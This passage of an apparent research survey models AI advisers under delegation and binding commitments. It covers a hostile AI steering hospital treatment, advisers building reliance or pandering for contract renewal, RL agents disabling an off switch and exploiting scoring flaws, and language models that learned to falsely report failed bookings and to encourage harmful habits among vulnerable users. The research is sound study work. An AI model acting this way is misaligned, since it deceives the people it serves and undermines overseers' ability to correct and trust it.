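Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the decision maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. With a veto, she can reject a proposal and fall back on the status quo, so the adviser has to consider what she will accept as well as what it wants. Dessein also found cases in which she should hand the decision to an intermediary. If the adviser's bias is 0.3, a head nurse with a bias of 0.15 could get two-message advice from it. Letting the nurse decide would give the hospital a loss of about 0.066, which is less than the loss from either ignoring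 the adviser or obeying it.

The comparison assumes that the adviser slants its messages whenever the hospital is free to discount them. If the adviser reported what it saw, the hospital would lose nothing under free advice and would still lose 0.01 under delegation. An AI forecaster trained on old records, with no stake in the treatment, could be this kind of adviser.

People are often more honest than the theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a laboratory game in which a manager had to pick one of three projects and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. Both wanted the same project in three of the situations and different projects in the fourth. The manager could either choose after hearing a message from the worker, or rule out some of the projects and let the worker choose from the rest. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted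 it when interests conflicted. Their messages were more informative than the simplest equilibria predict, particularly when a conflict was likely.

The managers often kept the decision themselves. Those who delegated imposed tighter restrictions when a conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts, but the choice between listening and delegating showed no significant steady trend as conflict became more likely. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few trusting managers may have been enough to keep the messages useful. If some managers believe the messages they receive, a worker who shares their interests has more to gain from speaking plainly.

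### Formal and real authority

In the nursing example, the hospital can undo the adviser's bias by subtracting 0.1, but decision makers often have no such correction. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who must choose among several projects, some of them disastrous, that look identical until somebody investigates them. A subordinate may find out which project is which, and if he does, he recommends the one he likes best.

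Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who has investigated the projects has both. If she hasn't investigated them, she will approve the subordinate's recommendation, because any other project she picked might be much worse. The subordinate then has real authority, though the superior keeps the formal right to decide.

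This is a more charitable explanation of why advice becomes binding in practice. A doctor who approves 60 recommendations in an afternoon without reading the records may be making the best choice she can with what she knows. In the model, overload and urgency increase the subordinate's real authority because they leave the superior less able to investigate. Requiring several superiors to agree before they intervene also increases it. A hospital that gives its doctors more cases can therefore bring the advice much closer to binding without changing any rule about who decides.

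Another reason to delegate formally in the model is that it encourages the subordinate to investigate. Suppose the superior learns the facts for herself half the time, and her favourite project is worth 80% as much to the subordinate as his own favourite. If she has the final word, his investigation matters only in the half of cases where she knows nothing, so it is worth 0.5 of his favourite project to him. If he has the final word, investigating gets him his favourite instead of a half chance of hers, so it is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The drawback for her is that he will sometimes choose his favourite even when she knows of a project she would prefer.

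For an AI adviser, the vendor's spending on the system probably corresponds to the subordinate's effort. A vendor might spend more on fitting a model to a hospital's own patients if doctors could not overrule the result. But once the system is built, the possibility that a doctor will disagree doesn't make its analysis less thorough, so this argument for binding is weaker.

Aghion and Tirole find that a superior's formal authority can encourage her subordinate to share more information with her if their interests are close. If their interests differ enough, he may share less when she has that authority, because she could use what he tells her to overrule him.

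### Honest advice that people only partly follow

Binding can also matter when the adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, as in the earlier example of a new treatment with an unfamiliar second step. Suppose such a treatment is worth 10 to the patient if the doctor carries out the second step and −20 if she skips it, while a safe alternative is worth 4. If the doctor follows each recommendation with probability *a* and otherwise does what she usually does, which is to use the safe treatment and skip the second step, then starting the risky treatment is worth

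10*a* − 20(1 − *a*) = 30*a* − 20

This is more than 4 only when *a* is above 0.8, so below that rate an honest adviser should recommend the safe treatment.

If the adviser recommends the risky treatment anyway, a doctor with an adherence rate of 0.4 starts it 40% of the time and then usually skips the second step. Her patients average −0.8, compared with 4 if the adviser had never mentioned the treatment.

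The example uses the model from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, who proved that for any adherence rate strictly between 0 and 1, there is some problem in which the advice that would be best under full adherence does worse than current practice by an arbitrarily large margin. They also proved that if the adviser adjusts its recommendations to the adherence rate, the best achievable result never gets worse as adherence rises. This is because an adviser whose recommendations people follow 90% of the time can imitate one with 60% adherence by recommending current practice in a random third of cases.

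That second result favours binding, but it assumes that the adviser understands the problem correctly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give another example in which the adviser is right about starting a new treatment but wrong about what to do next, and the practitioner's habit is the better second step. Following the adviser completely is worth 0.55 and ignoring it is worth 0.50, but following it half the time at each step is worth about 0.78. A binding commitment would prevent the practitioner from taking the better second step.

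The adherence rate also doesn't change the best advice when decisions are separate. If each patient needs one decision that doesn't affect the next patient, the adviser should recommend the best action however often the doctor listens. Low adherence then reduces the benefit of good advice but doesn't make it dangerous. It can make good advice dangerous in treatments, repairs and other sequences where an early step helps only if somebody completes the later ones.

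The loss from designing advice for full adherence depends on what people do when they ignore the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a machine that wears out, with an operator who could repair it or wait. When the operator's habit was never to repair, advice designed for full adherence lost as much as 13.34% of the return from advice adjusted for partial adherence, but lost nothing once the adherence rate reached 0.88. When the operator's habit was to repair a broken machine, the loss was at most about 0.5% for adherence rates above 0.35, and about 4% for lower rates.

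An institution can get some of the benefit of a commitment by telling the adviser how often people follow its advice, or by letting the adviser find out. In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) designed a system that estimates adherence from the share of its recommendations a person has followed so far, and learns which recommendations work best given that estimate. They proved that it converges on the best recommendations, and tried it on an inventory problem. The proof assumes that the person's adherence rate is fixed and that the system knows what she does when she ignores it. The model doesn't cover a system that could raise the rate by choosing more agreeable recommendations.

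### An adviser that may be hostile

In the models so far, the decision maker knows the adviser's objective. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI system that may share her objective or may be trying to do as much harm as possible. She cannot tell which, but she can limit what the system influences.

In the main example, a hospital knows from past data that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. It gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each it treats needlessly. The hospital gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into two groups, containing 40% and 60% of them, and asks what share of each group needs treatment. It will treat any group whose reported share is at least half, so the report determines who gets treated.

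Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. A friendly AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the hospital's records. The hospital then treats 60% of its patients, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

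The hospital can limit the damage by giving the AI a less powerful attribute. Suppose only 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute picks out 10% of all patients. The AI can now cause at most 10% of patients to be treated wrongly. It cannot persuade the hospital to treat the other 90%, because at least 45% of all patients would have to need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 30% do. But a friendly AI can also help only 10% of patients, so the limit reduces the possible benefit and the possible harm by the same amount.

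In this case, if the hospital weighs the two extremes by how likely the AI is to be friendly or hostile, it has no reason to choose a middle course. It should give the AI full influence if the chance of hostility is below one half and none if it is above. A small allowance makes sense for a hospital that has decided in advance how much mistreatment it can accept.

A partial limit is more useful when the share of patients in need is closer to half. With 40% of patients in need, restricting the AI's influence to just under 20% of patients gives a best case of about 0.2 and a worst case of about −0.2, compared with 0.4 and −0.6 for full influence. The limit gives up 0.2 of possible gain to avoid 0.4 of possible loss. The hospital should give the AI full influence if the chance that it is hostile is below a third, limited influence if the chance is between a third and a half, and no influence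 if it is higher.

The right limit can differ between groups of patients in the same hospital. Fudenberg and Liang compare one group in which 65% need treatment with another in which 52% do. By their formula, the hospital should start restricting the AI in the first group once the chance that the AI is hostile passes about 13%, but not until about 48% in the second. Treating everyone works fairly well in the first group, so the hospital gives up little by limiting the AI there. It gives up more in the second group, where treating everyone is barely better than treating nobody.

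These figures come from extreme cases, in which the attribute predicts need perfectly and a hostile AI knows everything about it. Real harm and benefit would usually be smaller. The protection also depends on the hospital's records of how many patients need treatment. If the hospital has followed the AI for years and has no hold-out, those records may be out of date, and a false report becomes harder to rule out.

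### Deciding what to delegate

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, point out that the models of Dessein and of Aghion and Tirole assume a known bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. Even a small chance of a large bias can change the answer in the nursing example. If the adviser's bias has a nine in ten chance of being 0.1 and a one in ten chance of being 0.9, the average loss from delegating is 0.09, which is more than the loss from ignoring the adviser.

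A December 2025 paper treats delegation as a decision under uncertainty about how accurate the adviser's beliefs are, how closely its values match the decision maker's, and which problems and options it has access to (its reach). Whether the decision maker should delegate depends heavily on how much she would delegate.

A decision-maker needs extreme trust in an adviser to be willing to delegate every possible decision to it. Even if the adviser shares her values, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, she must expect the same. If its values may differ from hers, learning exactly what it believes and wants must lead her to adopt its preferences between actions. A hospital that promised to follow an AI system on every matter would need this kind of trust, but if the promise covered only one type of decision, the system would only need to do better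 on average than the hospital would on its own.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the narrower choice with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get 0. If she decides alone, she always opens it and averages 2. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding. If he shared her goals, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But opening the box also gives Bob a private gain of 4 or a private loss of 3, with equal probability. This stake changes his choices in ways that lower Alice's average by 0.42, which is more than the 0.33 his information adds. She would average only 1.92 if he decided, so she should keep the decision.

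Reach, meaning the range of options someone can act on, can outweigh both. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can access three boxes, while Bob can access those three and two better ones. If each faces one of their own boxes at random, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob averages 1.9. Alice should therefore let Bob act for her, even if he charges a moderate fee. Greater reach can also be a reason not to delegate, because an adviser with more options may have access to much worse ones.

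This framework compares handing over the decision with deciding alone. It leaves out the option of hearing the adviser's forecast and then deciding, which is what an institution gives up when it turns free advice into a binding commitment. In one of the paper's examples, a woman thinks that rain is as likely as not, and her adviser will forecast either 60% or 40%. She believes the adviser is so cautious that rain is certain when it forecasts 60% and impossible when it forecasts 40%. Letting it bet on rain for her is never worse than betting without its help, whatever the bet costs. But if a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains costs 90 cents, the adviser will refuse it even when it forecasts 60%. If she could hear that forecast before choosing, she would buy the ticket, expecting to make 10 cents.

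## Models in which the adviser can change how much it is followed

In most models of delegation, the decision maker chooses how much she will follow the adviser before it recommends anything. Real institutions tend to adjust this over time. Doctors follow an adviser more after it has impressed them, and hospitals review their contracts every few years. The adviser's recommendations can then affect how much it is followed later, which may give it a reason to choose them for that effect.

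### When adherence is worth influencing

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for whether a system has a reason to influence something. They use a causal influence diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the system's decision and its reward. To test a variable, they imagine changing only that variable, to the value it would have had under a different decision. If this changes the expected reward under every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the variable. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

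An AI adviser's recommendations can affect its reward by changing adherence. Suppose a vendor earns a fee for each recommendation that doctors carry out, and the doctors are free to decline. Recommendations affect the doctors' trust, which affects adherence and therefore the fee. The hospital can break this path in two places. If it permanently binds itself to follow the recommendations and enrols patients automatically, no recommendation can change adherence. If it pays a flat fee regardless of what the doctors do, adherence can't change the reward. But if the hospital is less likely to renew the flat-fee contract when doctors ignore the system, adherence affects the reward again.

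Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to maximize clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, and a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system has an incentive to make the user more emotional. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made. A hospital could similarly score each recommendation by how well a separate model predicts the patient would do if the doctor followed it, so that the score wouldn't depend on whether the doctor actually did. This works only if the separate model's training data do not already reflect the adviser's influence.

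An adviser that gives good recommendations will probably raise adherence as a side effect, even if its reward doesn't depend on adherence, so a rising adherence rate is weak evidence that the adviser is optimizing for reliance.

The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and drawing them correctly requires knowing which variables affect which others. The second limitation is more serious for binding commitments, because a hospital may believe that its commitment is permanent when the adviser's recommendations can still affect whether the commitment lasts.

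### Permanent and renewable commitments

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares a public official who keeps her power whatever she decides with one who must win re-election. An AI adviser whose recommendations are binding could be in either position, depending on whether the commitment comes up for renewal.

The model has two decisions, one after the other, each with two options. The public thinks one option is more likely to be right. The official knows which is right, but she may not want what the public wants. She values both getting her way and staying in office.

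Suppose a hospital choosing on its own would be right 60% of the time, and there is a 70% chance that its adviser shares its aims. If the adviser shares them, it prefers the right option. Otherwise, it prefers the wrong one. Under a permanent commitment, the adviser always recommends what it prefers, so the hospital gets an average of 1.4 out of two decisions right.

Now suppose the hospital decides whether to renew the commitment after the first decision but before it knows the outcome. If the adviser values renewal more than the first decision, it recommends whatever the hospital already believes is best, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. The hospital gets 0.6 from the first decision and 0.7 from the second. Advisers of both kinds make the same recommendation, so the hospital learns nothing about the adviser's aims.

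An adviser that cares more about the first decision recommends what it prefers. The hospital then renews the adviser only if it recommended what the hospital expected. This removes some good advisers, but removes bad ones more often.

An adviser that wants to be renewed recommends the right option, whatever its aims, if the hospital is likely enough to learn, before it decides on renewal, whether the first decision was right.

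| Arrangement | Average right decisions out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Hospital decides alone | 1.20 |
| Permanent commitment | 1.40 |
| Renewable, adviser cares more about renewal, outcome unknown | 1.30 |
| Renewable, adviser cares more about the decision, outcome unknown | 1.44 |
| Renewable, adviser cares more about renewal, outcome usually known | 1.70 |

Renewal therefore gives both the best and the worst results of any commitment in the table, depending on whether the hospital can tell good advice from bad in time. A full commitment makes this harder because it leaves no untreated patients for comparison. A hospital that follows every recommendation, keeps no hold-out and reviews the contract every year is probably closest to the 1.30 row.

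If renewal is worth 1.25 times as much to the adviser as the first decision, the hospital could also promise to renew only 80% of the time after the recommendation it expected, and never after the other one. The adviser would then gain nothing by pandering, and the average would rise to 1.43. But the hospital would have to keep its promise to drop some advisers at random, which Maskin and Tirole treat as possible only if a contract can enforce it.

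Renewal also changes what an adviser has reason to find out. In the model, an official who could lose office by acting on new information has less reason to gather it and more reason to commission opinion polls. A vendor in the same position might spend less on predicting what patients need and more on predicting what the hospital's managers expect to hear. However, Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials with permanent power should have narrower discretion, because the public cannot use their decisions to identify and remove the bad ones.

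A different problem is that a fixed end date can keep a decision maker from ever consulting the adviser. In *Too good to be truthful* (Schottmüller 2016), a decision maker follows every recommendation until she ends the relationship. In each round, one option suits her and one pays the adviser a bonus, and these are usually different options. If both sides know which round is the last, the adviser has nothing to lose by then and recommends the bonus option. The decision maker expects this and ends the relationship before that round. The previous round then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

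An open-ended relationship can support honest advice, because the adviser risks being dismissed and losing future bonuses. This threat weakens as the adviser's reputation for competence improves, since a few bad results then look like bad luck. The adviser becomes freer to recommend the option that pays it a bonus, so the decision maker must sometimes dismiss even a very competent adviser after bad advice to keep the threat credible. The adviser in Schottmüller's model cares only about bonuses, whereas one that shared some of the decision maker's aims would have another reason to be honest, even in a last round with no future bonuses to lose.

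### Advice that protects a reputation

An adviser may want to be believed even if no one has formally committed to following its advice. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, showed how someone whose motives are unknown can become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information, and when that person benefits from exploiting the credibility. A hostile adviser could give accurate advice on many routine cases to gain influence over one important case, so a good record is only limited evidence of good motives.

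Morris (2001) proved in *Political Correctness* that even an adviser that wants exactly what the decision maker wants may distort its advice to stay credible. His motivating example is a social scientist who isn't racist and believes that an affirmative action policy is a mistake. If she says so, the policy maker may suspect her of racism and discount her advice on everything else. She may recommend the policy instead so that he will listen to her later.

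Suppose a hospital thinks an AI adviser is equally likely to be honest or to be biased towards selling nursing hours. A biased adviser always recommends extra care, while an honest one recommends it when its information suggests the patient needs it. This information is right 75% of the time. The hospital later finds out whether the patient needed the care.

If the adviser recommends extra care and the patient needed it, the hospital's confidence that the adviser is honest falls from 50% to 43%, because an honest adviser recommends care for 75% of such patients and a biased one recommends it for all of them. If the patient did not need it, confidence falls to 20%. A recommendation against extra care raises confidence to 100%, even if the recommendation was wrong, because a biased adviser would never have made it.

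An honest adviser therefore has a reason to recommend too little care now so that it can do more good later. With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that always reporting honestly stops being its best policy once the later decision matters about 12 times as much as the current one (assuming that a biased adviser would give both decisions equal weight). If the later decision matters enough, the honest adviser recommends against care so often that the hospital learns nothing from its current advice, and a biased adviser then has nothing to gain by recommending care.

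A longer relationship gives an honest adviser more time to earn a good reputation by telling the truth. But it also makes the harm from a few early lies matter less, and those lies earn the reputation sooner.

The hospital can therefore lose by paying attention to the adviser's record. But paying attention also makes biased advisers more careful and helps the hospital identify them. When the lost information matters more than these benefits, the hospital would do better if it could commit to ignoring the record. This is an argument for a commitment that doesn't depend on past recommendations.

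Handing over the decision doesn't solve the problem if the adviser still has a reputation to protect. Morris points out that an honest adviser with the power to decide could show its good faith by choosing conspicuously little of what a biased adviser would want. If a hospital's commitment is renewable, its patients could then get too little care even from an adviser that wants what is best for them.

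Morris's result depends on the hospital suspecting a bias in one known direction and on the adviser having information nobody can check. If the adviser could prove afterwards what it had seen, concern for its reputation could keep it honest. A hospital can log everything an AI system reads, but the log helps only if somebody can work out from it what an honest system would have recommended.

### Reliance that grows with use

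The decision makers in these models draw careful inferences from the adviser's record. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models habit instead. In its example, someone who asks an assistant for driving directions finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, she follows the route turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct it on her own.

The model tracks the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, ε. In each round she does what the adviser recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The share then changes as follows:

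next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η (cultivation) is how much the adviser's message builds reliance, and δ (decay) is how quickly reliance fades. Cultivation acts only on the remaining 1 − ε, so it has less effect as reliance grows.

Suppose the share ε starts at 0.2, cultivation η is 0.1 and decay δ is 0.02. The share is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.276 after one round, about 0.34 after two and about 0.66 after ten. If the adviser keeps cultivating, the share approaches η/(η + δ), or about 0.83. If the adviser stops after ten rounds, the share takes about 59 rounds to fall back to 0.2.

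The adviser can build reliance without recommending anything unusual. In the model, a flattering message can raise ε even if it tells the person to do what she was going to do anyway. A check for messages that push people towards different actions would miss this message.

Cultivation pays only if the adviser gains something from reliance. Oberman assumes that the adviser's reward is the user's approval, and that people who rely on an adviser second-guess it less and rate it higher. Each unit of ε adds α to the approval in every round. A message that cultivates reliance is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it costs *c* in approval now. If the adviser sends one such message and gives plain answers from then on, its gain is

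γαη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)) − *c*

where γ is the discount factor, which measures how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. The first term is the extra approval from all later rounds. Oberman proves that the adviser does best by always giving plain answers if

γ ≤ *c* / (αη + *c*(1 − δ))

Above this threshold, the adviser gains from cultivation if the share starts low enough. With α = 1, *c* = 0.1 and the earlier values for cultivation and decay, the threshold is about 0.51. If cultivation is ten times slower and reliance never fades, the threshold rises to about 0.91, so the adviser must be more patient.

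When reliance doesn't fade, the best policy above the threshold is to cultivate it early and then stop. With *c* and η both at 0.1 and α at 1, the adviser stops once the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice reaches about 0.89 if γ is 0.9, and about 0.99 if γ is 0.99. When reliance fades, the adviser may have to keep cultivating to maintain it. Oberman has no general formula for this case, but in one of his computed examples the adviser cultivates forever and the share settles at two-thirds.

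The best policy can depend on the length of the relationship. Suppose that at the end of each session the system's memory is erased and the user's reliance returns to zero. Let α be 1, the cost 0.1, cultivation 0.01 and γ 0.95, with no decay during the session. A cultivating message in the first round raises approval by 0.01 in each later round. The discounted gains add up to 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is less than the cost, and to 0.102 in a 16-round session, which makes cultivation worthwhile.

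The adviser has the same reward and abilities in both cases. If a developer tested an adviser that maximizes this reward, but used only 15-round sessions, the adviser would always give plain answers, and the developer would learn little about how it would behave in longer sessions.

### What limits on influence prevent

Oberman uses the model to test several safeguards. The weakest is a check at launch that no single message can change the person's behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. Every message passes this check, because a message can affect only the share of behaviour that follows advice, but that share can keep rising. He proves that if the check ignores the length of the adviser's horizon, the starting share alone cannot guarantee any limit on the loss short of total loss.

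A cap on ε works better, where something outside the conversation keeps ε at or below a fixed level whatever the adviser does. This limits how much the adviser can reduce the value the person can still secure for herself, but the guarantee can be loose. If γ is 0.9 and each round is worth at most 1 to her, a cap of 0.05 still allows a loss of up to 5 out of a possible 10. The adviser also still has an incentive to build reliance up to the cap, unless the cap is too low to leave room for it.

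A cap also does not undo harm that has already happened. Suppose the adviser recommends the same irreversible, harmful step in every round, and the person has a 5% chance of following the advice each time. After 14 rounds, the chance that she has taken the step is just over half.

Resetting the system's memory removes the incentive to cultivate if sessions are short enough, as in the 15-round example. The maximum length depends on how quickly the adviser can build reliance. If each message were ten times as effective, with cultivation of 0.1, the longest session without an incentive would fall from 15 rounds to two. Like a cap, a reset cannot undo an irreversible step. It also doesn't limit influence within a session. An adviser that cultivated at 0.1 throughout a 15-round session, for whatever reason, could raise ε from zero to 0.77 by the last round.

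The losses in these results are worst-case losses of control, so a person can suffer them without ending up worse off. If an adviser always recommends what she would have chosen anyway, she does as well as she would alone. But at a high ε, she couldn't protect herself if the adviser began to recommend something else.

The model also leaves out much of how people use advice. Reliance responds only to cultivation, so accurate advice does not increase it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of repeated human-AI interaction, cites research that found strong effects of an AI model's accuracy and people's past interactions with it. A person in Oberman's model can only follow a recommendation or ignore it. She cannot infer traffic ahead from a suggested turn and choose her own way around it. Oberman calls the recursion a caricature and presents his results as worst cases.

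The adviser's incentive to build reliance depends on its reward as much as on its patience. If reliance brought no extra approval, no amount of patience would make building it worthwhile. The adviser must also optimize over many rounds. If training rewarded each answer separately and the rating did not reflect reliance built up earlier, the adviser would not have this incentive. Selection between advisers could still favour those that build reliance, even if none of them plan ahead. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems behave in these ways.

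### What a full commitment leaves to gain

Oberman doesn't apply his model to institutions that bind themselves, but his formula can be extended to them. With cultivation of 0.1, decay of 0.02, a cost of 0.1, α of 1 and γ of 0.95, one cultivating message gains the adviser about 1.00 when ε is 0.2, 0.59 when it is 0.5 and 0.04 when it is 0.9. When ε is 1, there is no reliance left to build, so the message loses the adviser 0.1. An adviser whose recommendations the institution always carries out therefore has no reason to flatter anyone to increase adherence on the decisions already covered.

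This favours full commitment over free advice, but only while the adviser can treat the commitment as fixed. The same reward gives the adviser a reason to influence whether the commitment continues, how much it covers and how hard it is to leave.

The incentive to secure renewal can be large. Suppose the hospital will decide before the next round whether to renew permanently, and that without renewal adherence would fall from 1 to 0.2 and stay there. The adviser would then lose 0.8 of approval in each later round, a discounted total of 15.2 when γ is 0.95. A message that lowers current approval by 0.1 would therefore break even if it raised the chance of renewal by about 0.7 percentage points. If the decision were 20 rounds later, the message would have to raise the chance by about 1.8 points. An adviser under a renewable commitment might therefore give plain advice for most of the contract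 and slant it to secure renewal as the review approaches.

The scope of the commitment matters because ε can be 1 for one type of decision and much lower across the whole institution. If a hospital has bound itself on 30% of its decisions and ignores the adviser on the rest, ε is 0.3 overall. The adviser could still gain influence over the other 70%, for example by recommending more of whatever persuades managers to extend the commitment to staffing or discharge.

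The adviser also gains if leaving becomes harder. Oberman notes that people's ability to manage without advice can decline through disuse, even if the adviser has no incentive to cause this. A hospital whose staff no longer know how to choose patients for a care programme may renew a contract it would otherwise drop. An adviser that gains from renewal would have a reason to encourage this decline, for instance by recommending cuts to training or to the hold-out.

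A commitment with no renewal date reduces these incentives but probably can't remove them, because a hospital's board can rewrite its policy and a legislature can repeal a law. If the adviser's recommendations affect what those people believe, or how hard it would be for them to end the commitment, the diagram still contains a path from the recommendations to the reward that runs through whether the commitment survives.

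## Experiments on AI systems rewarded through people's responses

An adviser could gain from raising its adherence rate and still give straightforward advice, if its training didn't teach it to act on that incentive. Hudson's small networks learned to steer a simulated decision maker, but he had built the incentive to do so into their training. Other experiments show which training methods teach systems to act on such incentives, and what language models learn when they are rewarded for people's approval.

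### Learning from overridden actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies reinforcement learning systems when a supervisor sometimes replaces the action they choose. Some learning methods produce systems that ignore the overrides, while others produce systems that learn to avoid them. An adviser whose recommendations doctors can override is in a similar position.

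The methods differ in how they assign credit. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates how much reward each action leads to. If the supervisor replaces action A with action B, Q-learning updates its estimate for B, the action actually taken, so overriding A never lowers the estimate for A. Q-learning also values the next step as if the system could then take its best action without interference. Langlois and Everitt prove that, if every action keeps being tried in every situation, Q-learning settles on the behavior that would be best if nobody ever overrode it.

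Evolution strategies instead test many complete policies, add up the reward each one earns, and move towards the best. They therefore favour policies that earn more because the supervisor overrides them less often.

Langlois and Everitt demonstrated this in a small game where the system chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or for real. In the simulation, doing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1. For real, the same choices earn 2 and 3. But a supervisor first checks what the system would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real task and the system loses 3. One time in ten, the game puts the system in the setting it did not choose.

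| Learning method | Setting it chooses | In the simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each method reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. A system that always chose the real task and did it properly would average 1.8. Empirical Sarsa resembles Q-learning but values the next step by the action that actually took place, including any override. It learns to avoid situations where the supervisor will intervene, but not to change what it would do there. A variant that values the next step by the action the system would have picked behaves like Q-learning, so a small change in the training rule is enough to change what the system learns.

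Q-learning earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt call it arguably the best of these methods to have, because the supervisor can see that the scoring has a flaw. In another game, Q-learning left an off switch alone, while evolution strategies and empirical Sarsa disabled it. But ignoring interference was a drawback in a third game, where the system could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning drank the whisky, and the two methods that had disabled the switch avoided it.

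A hospital would face the same trade-off. An adviser trained like Q-learning has no incentive to adjust its recommendations so that doctors accept them, so a binding commitment should make little difference to what it recommends. But it would also recommend a new treatment whose second step doctors usually skip, because it learns as though they will complete it. An adviser that adapts to overrides would avoid that mistake, but it would also learn which recommendations doctors tend to accept. Training that scores a system on its total results is probably closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning.

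### Selection between versions

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that training a system only for immediate reward does not rule out reliance-building, whose reward comes later, if a second process selects among the trained systems. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the training method would lead the system to learn it. The causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues can show only that an incentive is present.

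One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. A learner trained for immediate reward should therefore not cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. None of them looked ahead, but those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the worst were replaced.

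Q-learning could fail the test even without selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner usually repeats its last move, so most of its cooperative moves followed another cooperative move, which had already raised the reward. Q-learning therefore credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that earned its score by predicting which articles users would click. Users became more interested in whatever topic the service showed them, and those who disliked the top article used the service less. Selection among 20 recommenders made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, selection caused more change only when accuracy was above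 60%, and less change below that. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can increase drift but not how large the effect is among real readers.

In a hospital, the equivalent would be a vendor that runs 20 variants of its adviser on different wards and, every few months, copies those with the highest adherence rates. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's behaviour went to the next. With some exceptions, this reduced cooperation in the simple games to near its ordinary level, but it did not work well for the news service. A vendor therefore could not count on rotating variants between wards to work.

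### Language models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded language models for winning the user's approval, the kind of reward that Oberman assumes in his model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. Each round of training made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers these users had liked.

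Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to mark down answers that admitted it, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether they should do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. This setting is the closest to influence over adherence, because the reward depended on what users did after hearing the advice. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for everyone to have a good experience.

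The researchers also tested what happens when few users reward bad advice. In conversations resembling therapy, some users approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit, and the rest did not. Even when only 2% of users approved, the model learned to recognize them from details of their background, and it encouraged their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A hospital could easily miss this in an audit. If 2% of consultations involve doctors who reward flattery, there is more than a one-in-three chance that a random sample of 50 consultations will include none with those doctors.

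On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than the original. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, though not always. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to discourage people from booking. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer, so a hospital that reads its adviser's explanations could be falsely reassured.

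The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2, a family of Google models, up to a version with 27 billion parameters. But all the users were simulated, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Exploratory runs with up to ten steps did not make the harm noticeably worse, because training was too unstable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI systems can learn to win immediate approval, but it does not show one giving up approval now to build reliance for later, as in Oberman's model.

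### Models that learned to convince evaluators

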